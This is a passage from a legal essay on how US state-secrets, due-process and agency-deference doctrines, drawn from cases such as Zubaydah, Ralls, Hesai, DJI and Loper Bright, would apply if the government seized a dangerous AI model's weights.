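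The government's evidence might include classified test results, or intelligence that a foreign service was about to steal the weights. Even the test questions could be secret, because a list of the steps at which amateurs usually fail to make a biological weapon would help an amateur make one. The lab might run its own test, get a much lower score and be unable to explain the difference. If officers had taken every copy of the weights, it could not run a new test.

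*Zubaydah* limits a company's ability to rely on what it already knows. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, asked two former CIA contractors who had designed the interrogation program for evidence about his treatment at a secret CIA prison. He wanted the evidence for prosecutors in Poland, where the European Court of Human Rights had found the prison was located. The CIA had never confirmed the location, and its director swore that confirmation would damage relations with foreign intelligence services. The Supreme Court held that the location could be a state secret even though it had been widely reported. It also held that confirmation by the contractors would amount to disclosure by the CIA, and it ordered the lower court to dismiss the request.

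A leaked evaluation of an AI model might therefore remain privileged until an official confirmed it was genuine. The government could also try to silence lab employees who had helped it run classified tests, since they would resemble the CIA's contractors. The argument is weaker for engineers who had tested the model independently, because their results would not reveal what the government had found. After seizing the weights, though, officials might claim that their department now controlled facts about the model, as *Reynolds* requires for the privilege. A judge would have to decide whether taking a company's property lets the government treat the company's knowledge as its own secret.

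The lab's own evidence could count against it. Justice Stephen Breyer concluded that Zubaydah had little need for the contractors' testimony, partly because so much was already public. Government lawyers could argue that a lab with thousands of its own test results does not need the government's. The lab should reply that the judge is reviewing the evidence officials relied on, and that its own results cannot show what the government's testers did.

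The wording of a request for evidence matters too. Twelve of Zubaydah's thirteen requests mentioned Poland, so almost any answer would have confirmed or denied the secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022) notes that some justices suggested he could try again with different questions. Justices Kagan and Gorsuch would have let this case continue, with protections such as code names for places. A lab's lawyers would do well to ask about the testing rather than the weapon recipe: how many times the testers ran the model, whether they had removed its safeguards, what they compared the results with, and whether their report expressed doubts. Officials could often answer those questions without revealing anything dangerous.

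The government had asked for "utmost deference" to its claim of secrecy. The majority did not go that far, and it held that the government must show why the privilege applies. But it quoted *Egan* on judges' reluctance to intrude on security matters, and Gorsuch complained that the majority had left out *Egan*'s exception for cases where Congress has provided otherwise. He thought judges had reason to be skeptical, because officials had defended the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War with a military report containing statements they knew to be false. He also cited figures, supplied by a group supporting Zubaydah, showing that the government invoked the privilege 16 times between 1961 and 1980 and at least 49 times between 2001 and 2021. The increase may partly reflect lawsuits over secret programs after the September 11 attacks.

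### Removing the evidence or letting only the judge read it

Judges sometimes review secret evidence ex parte and in camera, which means they read it in private and one side may not see it. When a judge reviews the finding itself this way, the judge can rely on a secret test result, and the government can win because of evidence the company never saw. If the state secrets privilege removes the test result from the case, the judge cannot use it to decide whether the finding was sound. A judge may also read a document in private just to check a claim of privilege. If the claim is valid, the judge must decide the case as though the document did not exist.

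Government lawyers would choose between these methods according to what the secret results showed. They would want the judge to read results that strongly supported the seizure, and would invoke the privilege to keep weak or contradictory results out of the case.

Keeping the classified tests out of the administrative record also carries a risk for the government, because a two-page public determination may not be enough to support the seizure. The company would ask the judge to set the order aside for lack of evidence, while the government would ask for dismissal, arguing that it could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

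*FBI v. Fazaga*, decided the day after *Zubaydah*, involved both methods. Three Muslim men in southern California alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. The trial judge read classified material in private and dismissed most of their claims because litigating them would risk disclosure, according to Midpage's *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), a summary of the case. The men pointed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires judges to review surveillance files in private and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. An appeals court agreed that this procedure replaced the privilege.

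The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, for reasons set out in the Congressional Research Service's *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022). The surveillance law never mentions the privilege, which the justices took as strong evidence that Congress had not meant to displace it. Courts also answer different questions under the two procedures, since surveillance can be unlawful and still be dangerous to reveal. The Court assumed without deciding that the private-review procedure covered the men's lawsuit. It sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the claims could proceed without the secret evidence.

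Under *Fazaga*, even if a law on dangerous AI models told judges to read classified evaluations in private, officials could still claim privilege over those evaluations, and the judge might never get to weigh them. The Congressional Research Service advises Congress to state clearly how the privilege should apply if Congress wants to limit it. It also quotes the Court as having "never suggested" that a party can defeat the privilege by showing that the government obtained the evidence unlawfully. If officials seized a model illegally and then tested it, the illegality alone would not force them to reveal the results.

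Judges still often read secret documents privately in other kinds of cases. On September 30, 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered the government to give him a secret legal memo on its military strikes against boats so that he could decide whether to release it. The American Civil Liberties Union, one of the plaintiffs, announced the order in *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). The judge in that freedom-of-information case was deciding what the public could see, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a secret evaluation justifies taking over a company.

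For an AI lab, private review has an advantage over the privilege because somebody outside the executive branch reads the evidence. But a judge reading alone may not notice that the testers used an outdated version of the model or counted a harmless answer as dangerous. The lab's engineers might spot either mistake in minutes if officials told them enough about the test.

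## Ralls, Xiaomi and Hesai: classified evidence and the right to reply

Even when the government can withhold classified evidence from a company, it may still have to show the company the unclassified evidence. The Ralls case established this for foreign-investment reviews. In March 2012 Ralls Corporation, a Delaware company whose two owners were executives of the Chinese manufacturer Sany, bought four small firms that held the permits, land rights and power contracts for wind farms in north-central Oregon. Ralls wanted to install Sany turbines there to show American buyers that they worked. But the Navy used restricted airspace in the area for low-level training and bombing. Three of the sites were within seven miles of that airspace, and the fourth was inside it, even after Ralls moved the site at the Navy's urging.

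The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for the government. Ralls sent CFIUS a 25-page notice in June, answered questions and gave a presentation. According to Ralls, officials never explained what worried them. In late July CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building, and on September 28 President Barack Obama ordered the company to sell.

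The White House order *Acquisition of Four U.S. Wind Farm Project Companies by Ralls Corporation* states the two findings that the statute requires, almost in the statute's own words, and its instructions are much longer. Ralls had 90 days to sell and 14 days to clear the sites, including the concrete foundations. Until the sale went through, federal employees could inspect equipment, copy records and interview staff. An order to take over an AI lab might similarly contain only a few lines on the danger, followed by several pages of instructions.

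### What a finality clause leaves open

The foreign-investment law's bar on judicial review, known as a finality clause, covers the President's action against a deal as well as the findings behind it. Ralls claimed unequal treatment, alleging that nine other wind projects in the area used foreign-made turbines, and the government conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the airspace. But the trial judge held that the clause barred both this claim and the claim that Obama had exceeded his powers, and Ralls did not appeal on either point. The judge's ruling counts against the theory that a company can avoid such a clause by arguing that the government acted outside the statute.

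Ralls did appeal on its claim that the government had taken its property without due process. Judge Henderson (2014), writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the company in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*. The clause barring judicial review covered the President's final decision, but she found no clear and convincing evidence in its wording or legislative history that Congress also meant to bar constitutional challenges to the steps leading up to that decision. She relied partly on a 1977 case in which the same court heard a Micronesian claimant's complaint that a war-damage commission had used secret evidence, even though Congress had made the commission's decisions "final and conclusive."

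Government lawyers also argued that the dispute was a political question that judges should not decide. Henderson answered by citing the cases on foreign terrorist organizations. To designate a group, the Secretary of State must find that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorist activity, and that this activity threatens American security or American citizens. Courts review the first two findings but refuse to review the third, on national security. Review under a law on dangerous AI models could divide in the same way. A judge could check whether a model had reached a score the law set on a specified test, but might decline to review the government's finding if the law required only a "threat to national security."

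Ralls had bought the wind farms knowing that the President might undo the purchase, and the government argued that this made its rights too uncertain to protect. Henderson disagreed, holding that Ralls had full rights under Oregon law once the purchase closed and that the government cannot escape the Constitution by announcing in advance that it may take property. A lab that trained a model after Congress had passed a seizure law could use that ruling to argue that the Constitution still protects its rights in the model.

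How much process a company should get depends on what it stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interests. Drawing on the terrorism cases, Henderson held that officials must at least give the company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence before the decision. Ralls's presentation to CFIUS did not meet this requirement because the company had not seen the evidence it needed to answer. Officials did not have to disclose classified evidence. The Morgan Lewis law firm memo *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* adds that officials might also withhold unclassified papers under executive privilege, which protects confidential deliberations.

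### What Ralls got

The D.C. Circuit sent the case back, and in November 2014 the trial judge set up a procedure, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Ralls could contest any claim of privilege and respond to the unclassified material, and CFIUS would then reconsider its advice to the President. CFIUS handed over 3,487 pages that month, according to Law360's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*. Obama's order stayed in force in the meantime. Ralls asked to sell its interest in the wind farms for $50,000, although the assets were worth $6 million, and the judge refused.

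Both sides dropped their lawsuits in November 2015 (Welitzkin, 2015, *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS*). According to a company statement, CFIUS agreed to let Ralls sell the development rights to an investor, Xieuxin Tang (cited in Martin, 2015, *CFIUS*). The parties did not announce whether Ralls received any money.

*Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, offers a plausible account of why the two sides settled. Neither court had shown any interest in second-guessing the security judgment, so Ralls risked losing after its earlier victory. The government avoided a ruling on whether CFIUS could issue binding orders without the President, a power that many lawyers in the field doubted it had. Ralls had won the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but it still gave up the wind farms.

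### Findings that judges did examine

Judges have reviewed the findings behind the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" more closely, because a cabinet secretary compiles the list and no finality clause protects the findings. A listed company cannot contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security and loses access to some Energy Department grants and loans. Listing is far milder than seizure, but it rests on findings of fact that a court can check against a record.

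The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi won in 2021 because the evidence against it was so weak. In January, the Pentagon had put the company on an earlier version of the list, a step that would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence and on an award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received from a Chinese ministry. In March, Judge Rudolph Contreras issued a preliminary injunction in *Xiaomi Corp. v. Department of Defense*. The law covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or defense industry, and he read that phrase to require some form of common ownership or effective control. Neither the investments nor the award came close to showing such a tie. Consumer electronics companies everywhere were investing in 5G and AI, and hundreds of entrepreneurs had received the same award. The Pentagon agreed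 in May to take Xiaomi off the list.

Two later challengers lost in district court in 2025, both before Judge Paul Friedman. One was Hesai, which makes lidar, the laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. To list Hesai as a Chinese military company, the Pentagon had to show that it contributed "to the Chinese defense industrial base." Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that Friedman rejected the Pentagon's reading, which would have made that phrase meaningless, and adopted Hesai's definition of the defense industrial base. Hesai still lost because Friedman did not think a company had to supply that base to be listed. An AI lab could likewise win on what a capability threshold means and then lose on whether its model had crossed it.

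The drone maker DJI lost before Friedman that September and appealed. The Pentagon had to show, among other things, that DJI was knowingly receiving Chinese government help through science and technology programs started by China's military planning apparatus. The Pentagon's public evidence was largely a news article reporting that a state planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers," a status that brings cash subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that being eligible for benefits does not prove that a company receives them.

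Judge Garcia upheld this finding for the D.C. Circuit in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (August 14, 2026). The article said that such centers "enjoy" the benefits, any company would be expected to use a lower tax rate, and DJI had a history of seeking other subsidies. Garcia found that this made the inference reasonable, which is all the substantial evidence test requires. DJI's lawyers asserted in their brief that the company had never received any help through this status, but he dismissed this as self-serving. Financial records might have been harder to dismiss, but DJI would have had to get them into the administrative record before the Secretary decided, which is a practical reason to want a right of reply.

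Lei Jun's award and DJI's status are similar evidence, since a Chinese state body granted each. The outcomes differed largely because the two laws required different proof. A ministry's award does not show that the ministry controls a company, but a title that comes with subsidies is decent evidence of government help. Congress made listing easier still for the Pentagon in 2024, when it made being chosen by the Chinese government as a "Single Champion," another official title, a ground for listing in itself. A seizure law could similarly ease the government's burden by requiring proof that a model "could assist" an attack, rather than proof that it can enable an amateur to carry one out.

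DJI also objected that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI said had the same status and made products with military uses. Garcia replied that an agency must explain itself when it departs from an earlier position, but nothing suggested that the Secretary had ever considered those companies. The Secretary did not have to investigate every similar business before acting against one. A lab's argument that a rival's model was just as dangerous would probably fail unless officials had tested that model and cleared it.

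### The part that only the judge can read

DJI won on one point, about secrecy. The Pentagon had blacked out all the text under the heading "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base" in the copy of the Secretary's report that DJI received.

The Pentagon followed the usual method for ex parte, in camera review. It put the redacted report in the public record, where DJI could read and challenge it, and gave the full report to the judge alone. The 2024 amendments expressly allow this when a listing rests on classified information. In July 2025 Friedman said he might need to read the secret reasoning (Foretek, 2025, *Judge May Review Classified DOD Evidence In DJI Drone Case*). He later decided he didn't need to, and upheld the finding using other parts of the report and arguments from the Pentagon's lawyers.

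Garcia held that this violated the *Chenery* principle, under which a court may judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave. The blacked-out reasoning might have been unrelated to the facts the lawyers were now citing. He declined to read the secret version himself and sent the question back to Friedman, who may examine it and decide whether it supports the finding. Friedman may also consider giving DJI or its lawyers some form of access.

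This ruling gives a company some protection even when it cannot see the evidence. If officials keep all their reasoning secret, government lawyers cannot supply public reasons of their own in court, and a judge must read what the officials relied on before upholding the finding. But the judge reads it without hearing the company's answer. In *Ralls*, Henderson quoted a 1959 Supreme Court decision's "immutable" principle that people must see the evidence against them so they can show it is untrue. She then confirmed that the principle does not extend to classified evidence, which the terrorism cases had left under the executive's control.

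An unclassified summary can partly fill the gap, depending on how specific it is, as DJI's redacted report shows. One section named an agency, a title, a year and a set of benefits, so DJI could look up the source and dispute the inference. The other section gave only a heading, which DJI could only deny. The 2024 amendments now require the Pentagon to publish a justification for every company it lists publicly. DJI's entry in the June 2026 list is a single paragraph alleging, among other things, a direct affiliation with China's armed police. DJI can deny the affiliation and perhaps produce records that suggest otherwise, but it cannot rebut a document or an informant's claim that it doesn't know about.

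For an AI lab, a useful summary would describe the test in enough detail for the lab's engineers to repeat it. They could do little with a statement that the model "provides significant assistance to novices." Even a detailed summary would not reveal what officials had left out, such as a second round of testing with a much lower score. Only someone with the full report could notice the omission, so the lab should ask the judge to compare the report with the summary.

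### Whether the reply has to come first

Four days after the DJI decision, the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai. The Pentagon had first listed the company in January 2024, and Hesai sued that May. *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*, in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, summarized a Financial Times report that government lawyers had concluded they could not win. In October the Pentagon canceled the listing and immediately listed Hesai again, with new grounds and more evidence. Hesai saw the record only after the second decision was final.

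Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon violated due process when it listed Hesai. The listing damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically barred it from government contracts, which together amount to a loss of liberty under the Constitution. The Pentagon therefore owed Hesai notice, the unclassified material and a chance to respond before the listing became final. DJI had made a similar claim and lost, because its lawyers argued on appeal only that the listing had effectively shut it out of its trade. That was hard to believe of a company with about 90 percent of the world's consumer drone market. A seized lab could avoid having to prove a loss of liberty, since the government would have taken its property, as it had taken Ralls's.

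The Pentagon said Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the outcome. Garcia answered that nobody could know what a proper reply would have achieved, particularly because the second decision rested on grounds Hesai had never had a chance to address. Nine days later, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had also penalized Anthropic without first giving it due process.

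The Pentagon's argument for delaying notice would be much stronger in a seizure case. It warned that companies with advance notice might hide their ties to the Chinese state by moving assets or concealing ownership. It cited a 1974 Supreme Court decision that let the government seize a yacht without warning, because the owner could otherwise have sailed it away, hidden it or destroyed it. Garcia saw no such danger with Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. To postpone the reply, officials must give a specific reason why notice would do harm in that case, beyond a general appeal to national security.

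Model weights are easier to move than a yacht. Someone at the lab could copy them to another country before its written reply was due, as government lawyers would surely point out. The lab could answer that it had already given officials the model for testing and had known about their concerns for months, much as Hesai had. It could also propose something short of seizure, such as a court order forbidding it to move the weights while it prepared its reply. If officials feared theft by a foreign spy, they could still argue that such an order would not stop the spy. On those facts, a judge might well allow them to seize first and hear the lab afterwards.

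Hesai's victory also did not get it off the list. Garcia left the 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, as the court had done in the terrorism cases. The Pentagon had already listed Hesai again in June 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) counts 65 other entities added in that update, including Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. If a court used the same remedy after a seizure, the government would keep the weights while it gave the lab a belated chance to respond.

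### Should courts review the threat itself?

Ralls could challenge the procedure but could not ask a court to decide whether its turbines were dangerous. In *Economic Security as National Security* (2026), Takiguchi argued that foreign investors should be able to challenge such security findings in court, because officials now treat a growing range of economic interests as matters of national security and the lack of review makes it easier for presidents to overreach. One of Takiguchi's examples is the U.S. Steel takeover, which CFIUS handled during an election. Takiguchi would adapt the approach courts already use to review the government's security decisions in economic sanctions cases. A judge would ask whether the foreign owner might take the feared action, whether that action would threaten national security, and whether other laws were inadequate to address the threat.

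The counterargument is that such judgments belong to the President. In *Ralls*, Henderson wrote that the court could not review the threat finding even without the finality clause, quoting an earlier ruling that judges have "neither aptitude, facilities nor responsibility" for such decisions. The government argued that Congress had chosen to supervise the President itself, through the reports the law requires. The finding is also hard to test because it is a prediction of what an owner "might" do, and evidence of good behavior so far does little to refute it.

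The listing cases partly support Takiguchi's position. They show judges reviewing security findings without taking over the Pentagon's job, and usually deferring to it. But the disputed findings in those cases were mostly about present facts, such as whether a company received subsidies. Takiguchi's proposal would also have judges review predictions of harm, which they are most reluctant to do.

Repealing the finality clause would not by itself bring about the review Takiguchi wants. The President's own acts would still fall outside the APA, and the Supreme Court has barred some claims that a president exceeded his statutory authority. Takiguchi therefore proposes that Congress expressly authorize courts to set aside a president's order when he exceeds or abuses his authority.

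## Loper Bright: who decides what a statute means

In his 2025 ruling on Hesai's listing, Judge Friedman rejected the Pentagon's definition of the Chinese defense industrial base and adopted Hesai's. Before June 2024, he might have had to ask only whether the Pentagon's definition was reasonable. Federal courts had followed that rule, known as Chevron deference, for 40 years when the Supreme Court abandoned it. A law on dangerous AI models would almost certainly contain words whose meaning a dictionary cannot settle, such as "substantial," and someone would have to interpret them before deciding whether a model fits them.

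### Chevron's two steps

The rule came from a 1984 case about the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat all the polluting equipment in an industrial grouping as a single source, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the statute allowed this. Under the rule, a court first asked whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue." If so, Congress's answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court moved to a second step and had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court found that Congress had not addressed the question and accepted the EPA's reading.

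The Court later justified this by presuming that Congress wants the agency that administers a statute to resolve its ambiguities.

Chevron would have been less useful for seizing a lab than it might seem. The Supreme Court largely confined deference to readings that an agency had adopted through public rulemaking or a formal hearing, and refused to apply it to questions of deep economic and political significance. A cabinet secretary who first explained a statute's meaning in an overnight seizure order would probably not have received deference. The Court itself had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016.

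### What the Court decided in 2024

Loper Bright, the case that ended Chevron, challenged a federal agency's rule that some boats in the Atlantic herring fishery carry observers and pay for them. The observers could cost up to $710 a day and cut a boat's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. The statute allowed the agency to require observers and named three groups that had to pay for them, but the herring boats were not among those groups. Two appeals courts relied on Chevron to uphold the rule.

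In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a six-justice majority, relied mainly on the APA, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law." The Act requires judges to be deferential on facts and policy but not on law. Roberts also rejected the presumption behind *Chevron*, because an ambiguity may show only that Congress could not answer a question or never thought of it. He wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, and that if a reading "is not the best, it is not permissible." The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the fishermen had to pay.

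Judges can still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute if they find it persuasive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned the reading is and whether the agency has held it consistently. A reading also carries more weight if the agency adopted it when the statute was new, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. A reading that first appeared in a seizure order might draw on that expertise, but the agency would have no history of holding it.

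Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress's instructions sometimes leave a gap, which the agency should fill. Roberts replied that courts routinely interpret technical statutes, with help from parties who know the subject. Kagan's argument is hard to dismiss for a phrase like "substantial risk," because legal research can't tell a judge whether a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is substantial. A judge's answer is also harder to revise than an agency's. Before *Loper Bright*, Adler (2021) defended deference in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, warning that courts can write a scientific judgment into law that later becomes obsolete. That could happen quickly in AI, where a test that seemed demanding when a judge approved it may be useless two years later. Congress can avoid the problem by expressly giving the choice to an official.

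### Meaning, discretion and fact

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give officials discretion. Roberts cited a nuclear safety law under which companies must report any defect that "could create a substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Other statutes tell an agency to act when it finds regulation "appropriate," or when a condition exists "in the judgment of" its administrator. When a statute's best reading gives an official discretion, the judge must respect that. But the judge decides how far the discretion extends, whether the Constitution allows Congress to grant it, and whether the official reasoned properly within its limits.

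Courts still review findings of fact deferentially, under the same arbitrary-and-capricious and substantial-evidence tests that applied before 2024. If evaluators report that a model completed 30 of 50 tasks, *Loper Bright* gives a judge no new power to reject that finding.

Cases are difficult when an official applies a statutory word to particular facts. In the 1940s the Supreme Court deferred to findings that newsboys were "employees" under labor law and that a railroad with arrangements at several coal mines was not a coal "producer." It refused to defer to a price official's decision on whether a warehouse was a "public utility," although the question looked much the same. Roberts described the deferential decisions as limited to determinations closely bound up with facts, and admitted that the Court had been "far from consistent" even about those. He did not give lower courts a clear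 rule for such cases, which would include a finding that a particular model "poses a substantial risk."

### One AI law in three wordings

Suppose Congress lets the commerce secretary take control of any AI model that meets a stated condition. Government testers give a new model the same biology test five times, and it scores 62 at best and 57 on average. Using these results and some intelligence about terrorist groups, the secretary estimates a 1 in 200 chance that someone will use the model within a year to kill at least 500 people. If the company that built the model sues, its prospects depend heavily on how Congress wrote the condition.

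| Condition in the law | What the court decides afresh | Where the court defers |
|---|---|---|
| The model "poses a substantial risk of mass casualties" | What "poses," "substantial" and "mass casualties" mean | The test results, the 1 in 200 estimate and perhaps whether this model fits the words |
| The same, "as determined by the Secretary" | How much the added words hand to the secretary, and the limits of that discretion | The same results and estimate, and the secretary's choices within those limits |
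| The model "scores above the published threshold" | What counts as a score, which test applies and whether the threshold was properly published | How the testers marked the answers, and the technical choice of test and threshold |

Under the plain wording, the company's lawyers would focus on "substantial." They might argue that it means more likely than not, or at least a chance of one in ten. The government would answer that even a small chance of many deaths is substantial because the harm is so great. The judge would choose between these readings without deferring to the secretary, and if the company's reading won, the seizure would fail even if the estimate of 1 in 200 was right. The meaning of "poses" is also open to argument. A model may add little to the danger if an amateur could learn the same things from a library, so the judge would have to decide whether the law covers all the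 risk or only the part the model adds. If the government's readings prevailed, the company would have to challenge the estimate itself, and judges are much more deferential on that question.

Adding "as determined by the Secretary" would help the government, but it is unclear how much. The nuclear law is more explicit because it requires the Commission to define the hazard in regulations. The company would argue that "determined" means only that the secretary finds the facts, and that the statute's words keep their best legal meaning. The government would argue that Congress wanted the secretary to decide how much risk was too much. The judge has to settle this first. If the government is right, the secretary may treat a 1 in 200 risk as substantial and need only give a sensible explanation. Some limits would remain. A model likely to cause a stock market crash does not threaten "mass casualties,"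 whatever the secretary determines, and a risk described as negligible in the secretary's own report cannot be substantial.

A published threshold leaves much less to argue about. If the threshold is 60, the case may depend on whether "scores" refers to the model's best attempt or its average, since only one of them is above 60. The judge would decide that independently and then compare two numbers, which the company could also check. But the company would lose the chance to argue that its model is safe, because seizure would depend only on the score, even if that exposed a harmless model that scored 61 and spared a dangerous one that scored 59.

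The numerical wording also moves the important decision earlier, to when someone picks the test and sets the threshold at 60 rather than 70. If Congress leaves that choice to the secretary, it is a discretionary technical judgment, and a court would probably accept it if the secretary explained it adequately. A lab that thinks the test is a poor measure of danger should object when the secretary proposes it, because by the time of a seizure the judge might consider only the score.

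A government worried about unforeseen dangers would want "as determined by the Secretary," because nobody can publish a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of. A company would generally prefer a numerical threshold. The plain wording gives the most power to judges, whose interpretations are hard to predict. The meaning of "supply chain risk," for example, was already in dispute in both of Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon.

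### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Courts still owe the 1 in 200 estimate deference under a separate line of cases, which *Loper Bright* did not overrule. The most important is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards for power plants to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would never leak, though nobody had yet found a site for the waste. An appeals court called the assumption arbitrary because the boards could not consider its uncertainty when deciding whether to grant a license.

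The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science," and that in such cases a court "must generally be at its most deferential." Government lawyers defending a seizure would rely heavily on this sentence, because a forecast of what people will do with a new AI model is at least as uncertain as a forecast about buried waste.

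But O'Connor gave two other reasons, and neither would help much with a seizure. The Commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose, as one entry in a table of environmental effects, whereas a secretary who takes over a company because of a forecast is using the forecast for much more than that. The Commission had also deliberately overestimated other entries, for instance by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site, which offset any optimism about leaks.

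The Commission had also disclosed its doubts. It published the ways the storage site might fail, including geological faults, a meteor strike and human intrusion, and explained why it thought each unlikely to matter. The environmental group that sued objected to the Commission keeping the uncertainty out of individual licensing decisions, but did not claim that the prediction itself was unreasonable. *Baltimore Gas* is therefore much better authority for a determination that discusses its own weaknesses than for a confident two-page determination that omits the evaluators' reservations. The company could also question the secretary's "special expertise" if the department had only recently begun testing AI models.

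Lower courts have often applied O'Connor's sentence without the rest of her reasoning. Adler describes decisions in which the D.C. Circuit promised an "extreme degree of deference" to agencies evaluating scientific data. The court has said that opponents of a mathematical model an agency relies on must show that it bears "no rational relationship" to the data, not just that it is imperfect.

Opponents have occasionally defeated an agency's technical finding in court. In 1994 the EPA lost a case over an industrial chemical known as MDI, which it had classed as a high-risk air pollutant. Its model assumed that people would breathe MDI as a gas, but undisputed evidence showed that the chemical was a solid at the temperatures the agency had assumed. The judges faulted the EPA for keeping its assumption despite that evidence. An AI company could make the same kind of argument if officials predicted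 that amateurs would use a model at home and the record showed that it needed a data center to run. A judge could see that mistake without resolving any scientific dispute.

The EPA lost again in 1999, over its limits on ground-level ozone. Ozone harms the lungs but also blocks ultraviolet light, and critics had submitted studies suggesting that less ozone would mean more skin cancer and cataracts. The EPA gave the studies no weight. The D.C. Circuit held that it had to consider them because the statute referred to "all identifiable effects" of a pollutant. The agency did so, found the studies too uncertain to matter, and kept its limits. Similarly, if a lab won because officials had ignored its safety tests, the government could read the tests, reject them and issue a new order.

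Adler would make an exception when an agency's action burdens a constitutional right that courts protect with heightened scrutiny, such as freedom of speech. Officials should not be able to weaken the right by describing the threat to it in technical language. Taking property does not by itself trigger that scrutiny, so the company would need to show that the seizure order restricted or punished speech. The government would respond that it was controlling a dangerous tool.

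A year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court strengthened deference to agencies. Seven County Infrastructure Coalition, a group of local governments, wanted to build an 88-mile railway out of the oil-rich Uinta Basin. According to The National Law Review, the federal Surface Transportation Board held six public hearings and received more than 1,900 comments. The Board studied the railway's own effects, but the D.C. Circuit faulted it for not fully analyzing the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed 8-0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the D.C. Circuit had failed to give the Board the "substantial judicial deference" that such cases require and had misread the environmental statute.

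Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, saw a clash between this sweeping deference and the Court's hostility to agencies in *Loper Bright*. The two decisions are consistent if judges interpret statutes and agencies decide how to investigate and predict, and The National Law Review accordingly treated the railway case as a gloss on *Loper Bright*. But Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) points out that the Court extended deference beyond scientific predictions to choices about the scope and detail of a study and about which effects count as significant. Most of those choices mix law with fact, so government lawyers could cite the railway case when asking a judge to accept that a model's risk is "substantial."

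The company has a good answer: the environmental law in both *Baltimore Gas* and the railway case requires agencies to study the consequences of a project but does not tell them what to decide. A seizure law would allow a seizure only if the risk existed. A court could therefore defer to an agency on how much to write about oil refineries without letting it decide that it has met the condition for taking over a company.

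### The tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decided for itself what an emergency law meant. President Donald Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The Act allows the President to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during such an emergency. On February 20, the Court held 6 to 3 that those words do not authorize tariffs.

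Roberts based this result on the statute's text. The Act lists nine things the President may do, including "block," "regulate," "compel" and "prohibit," but does not mention tariffs or duties. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. In almost 50 years, no president had used the Act to impose a tariff. *Loper Bright* was mainly about agencies, and the APA does not cover the President, but the majority did not defer to the President's reading either.

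The Court did not decide whether trade deficits were an "unusual and extraordinary threat," as the Act requires. The government maintained that no court could review the President's declaration of an emergency. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Roberts reasoned that if the President can gain a power just by making a declaration nobody can review, Congress is unlikely to have granted a huge power in vague words. Lawyers for a seized lab could similarly argue that when officials insist no judge may examine their finding about a model, they strengthen the case for reading their powers narrowly.

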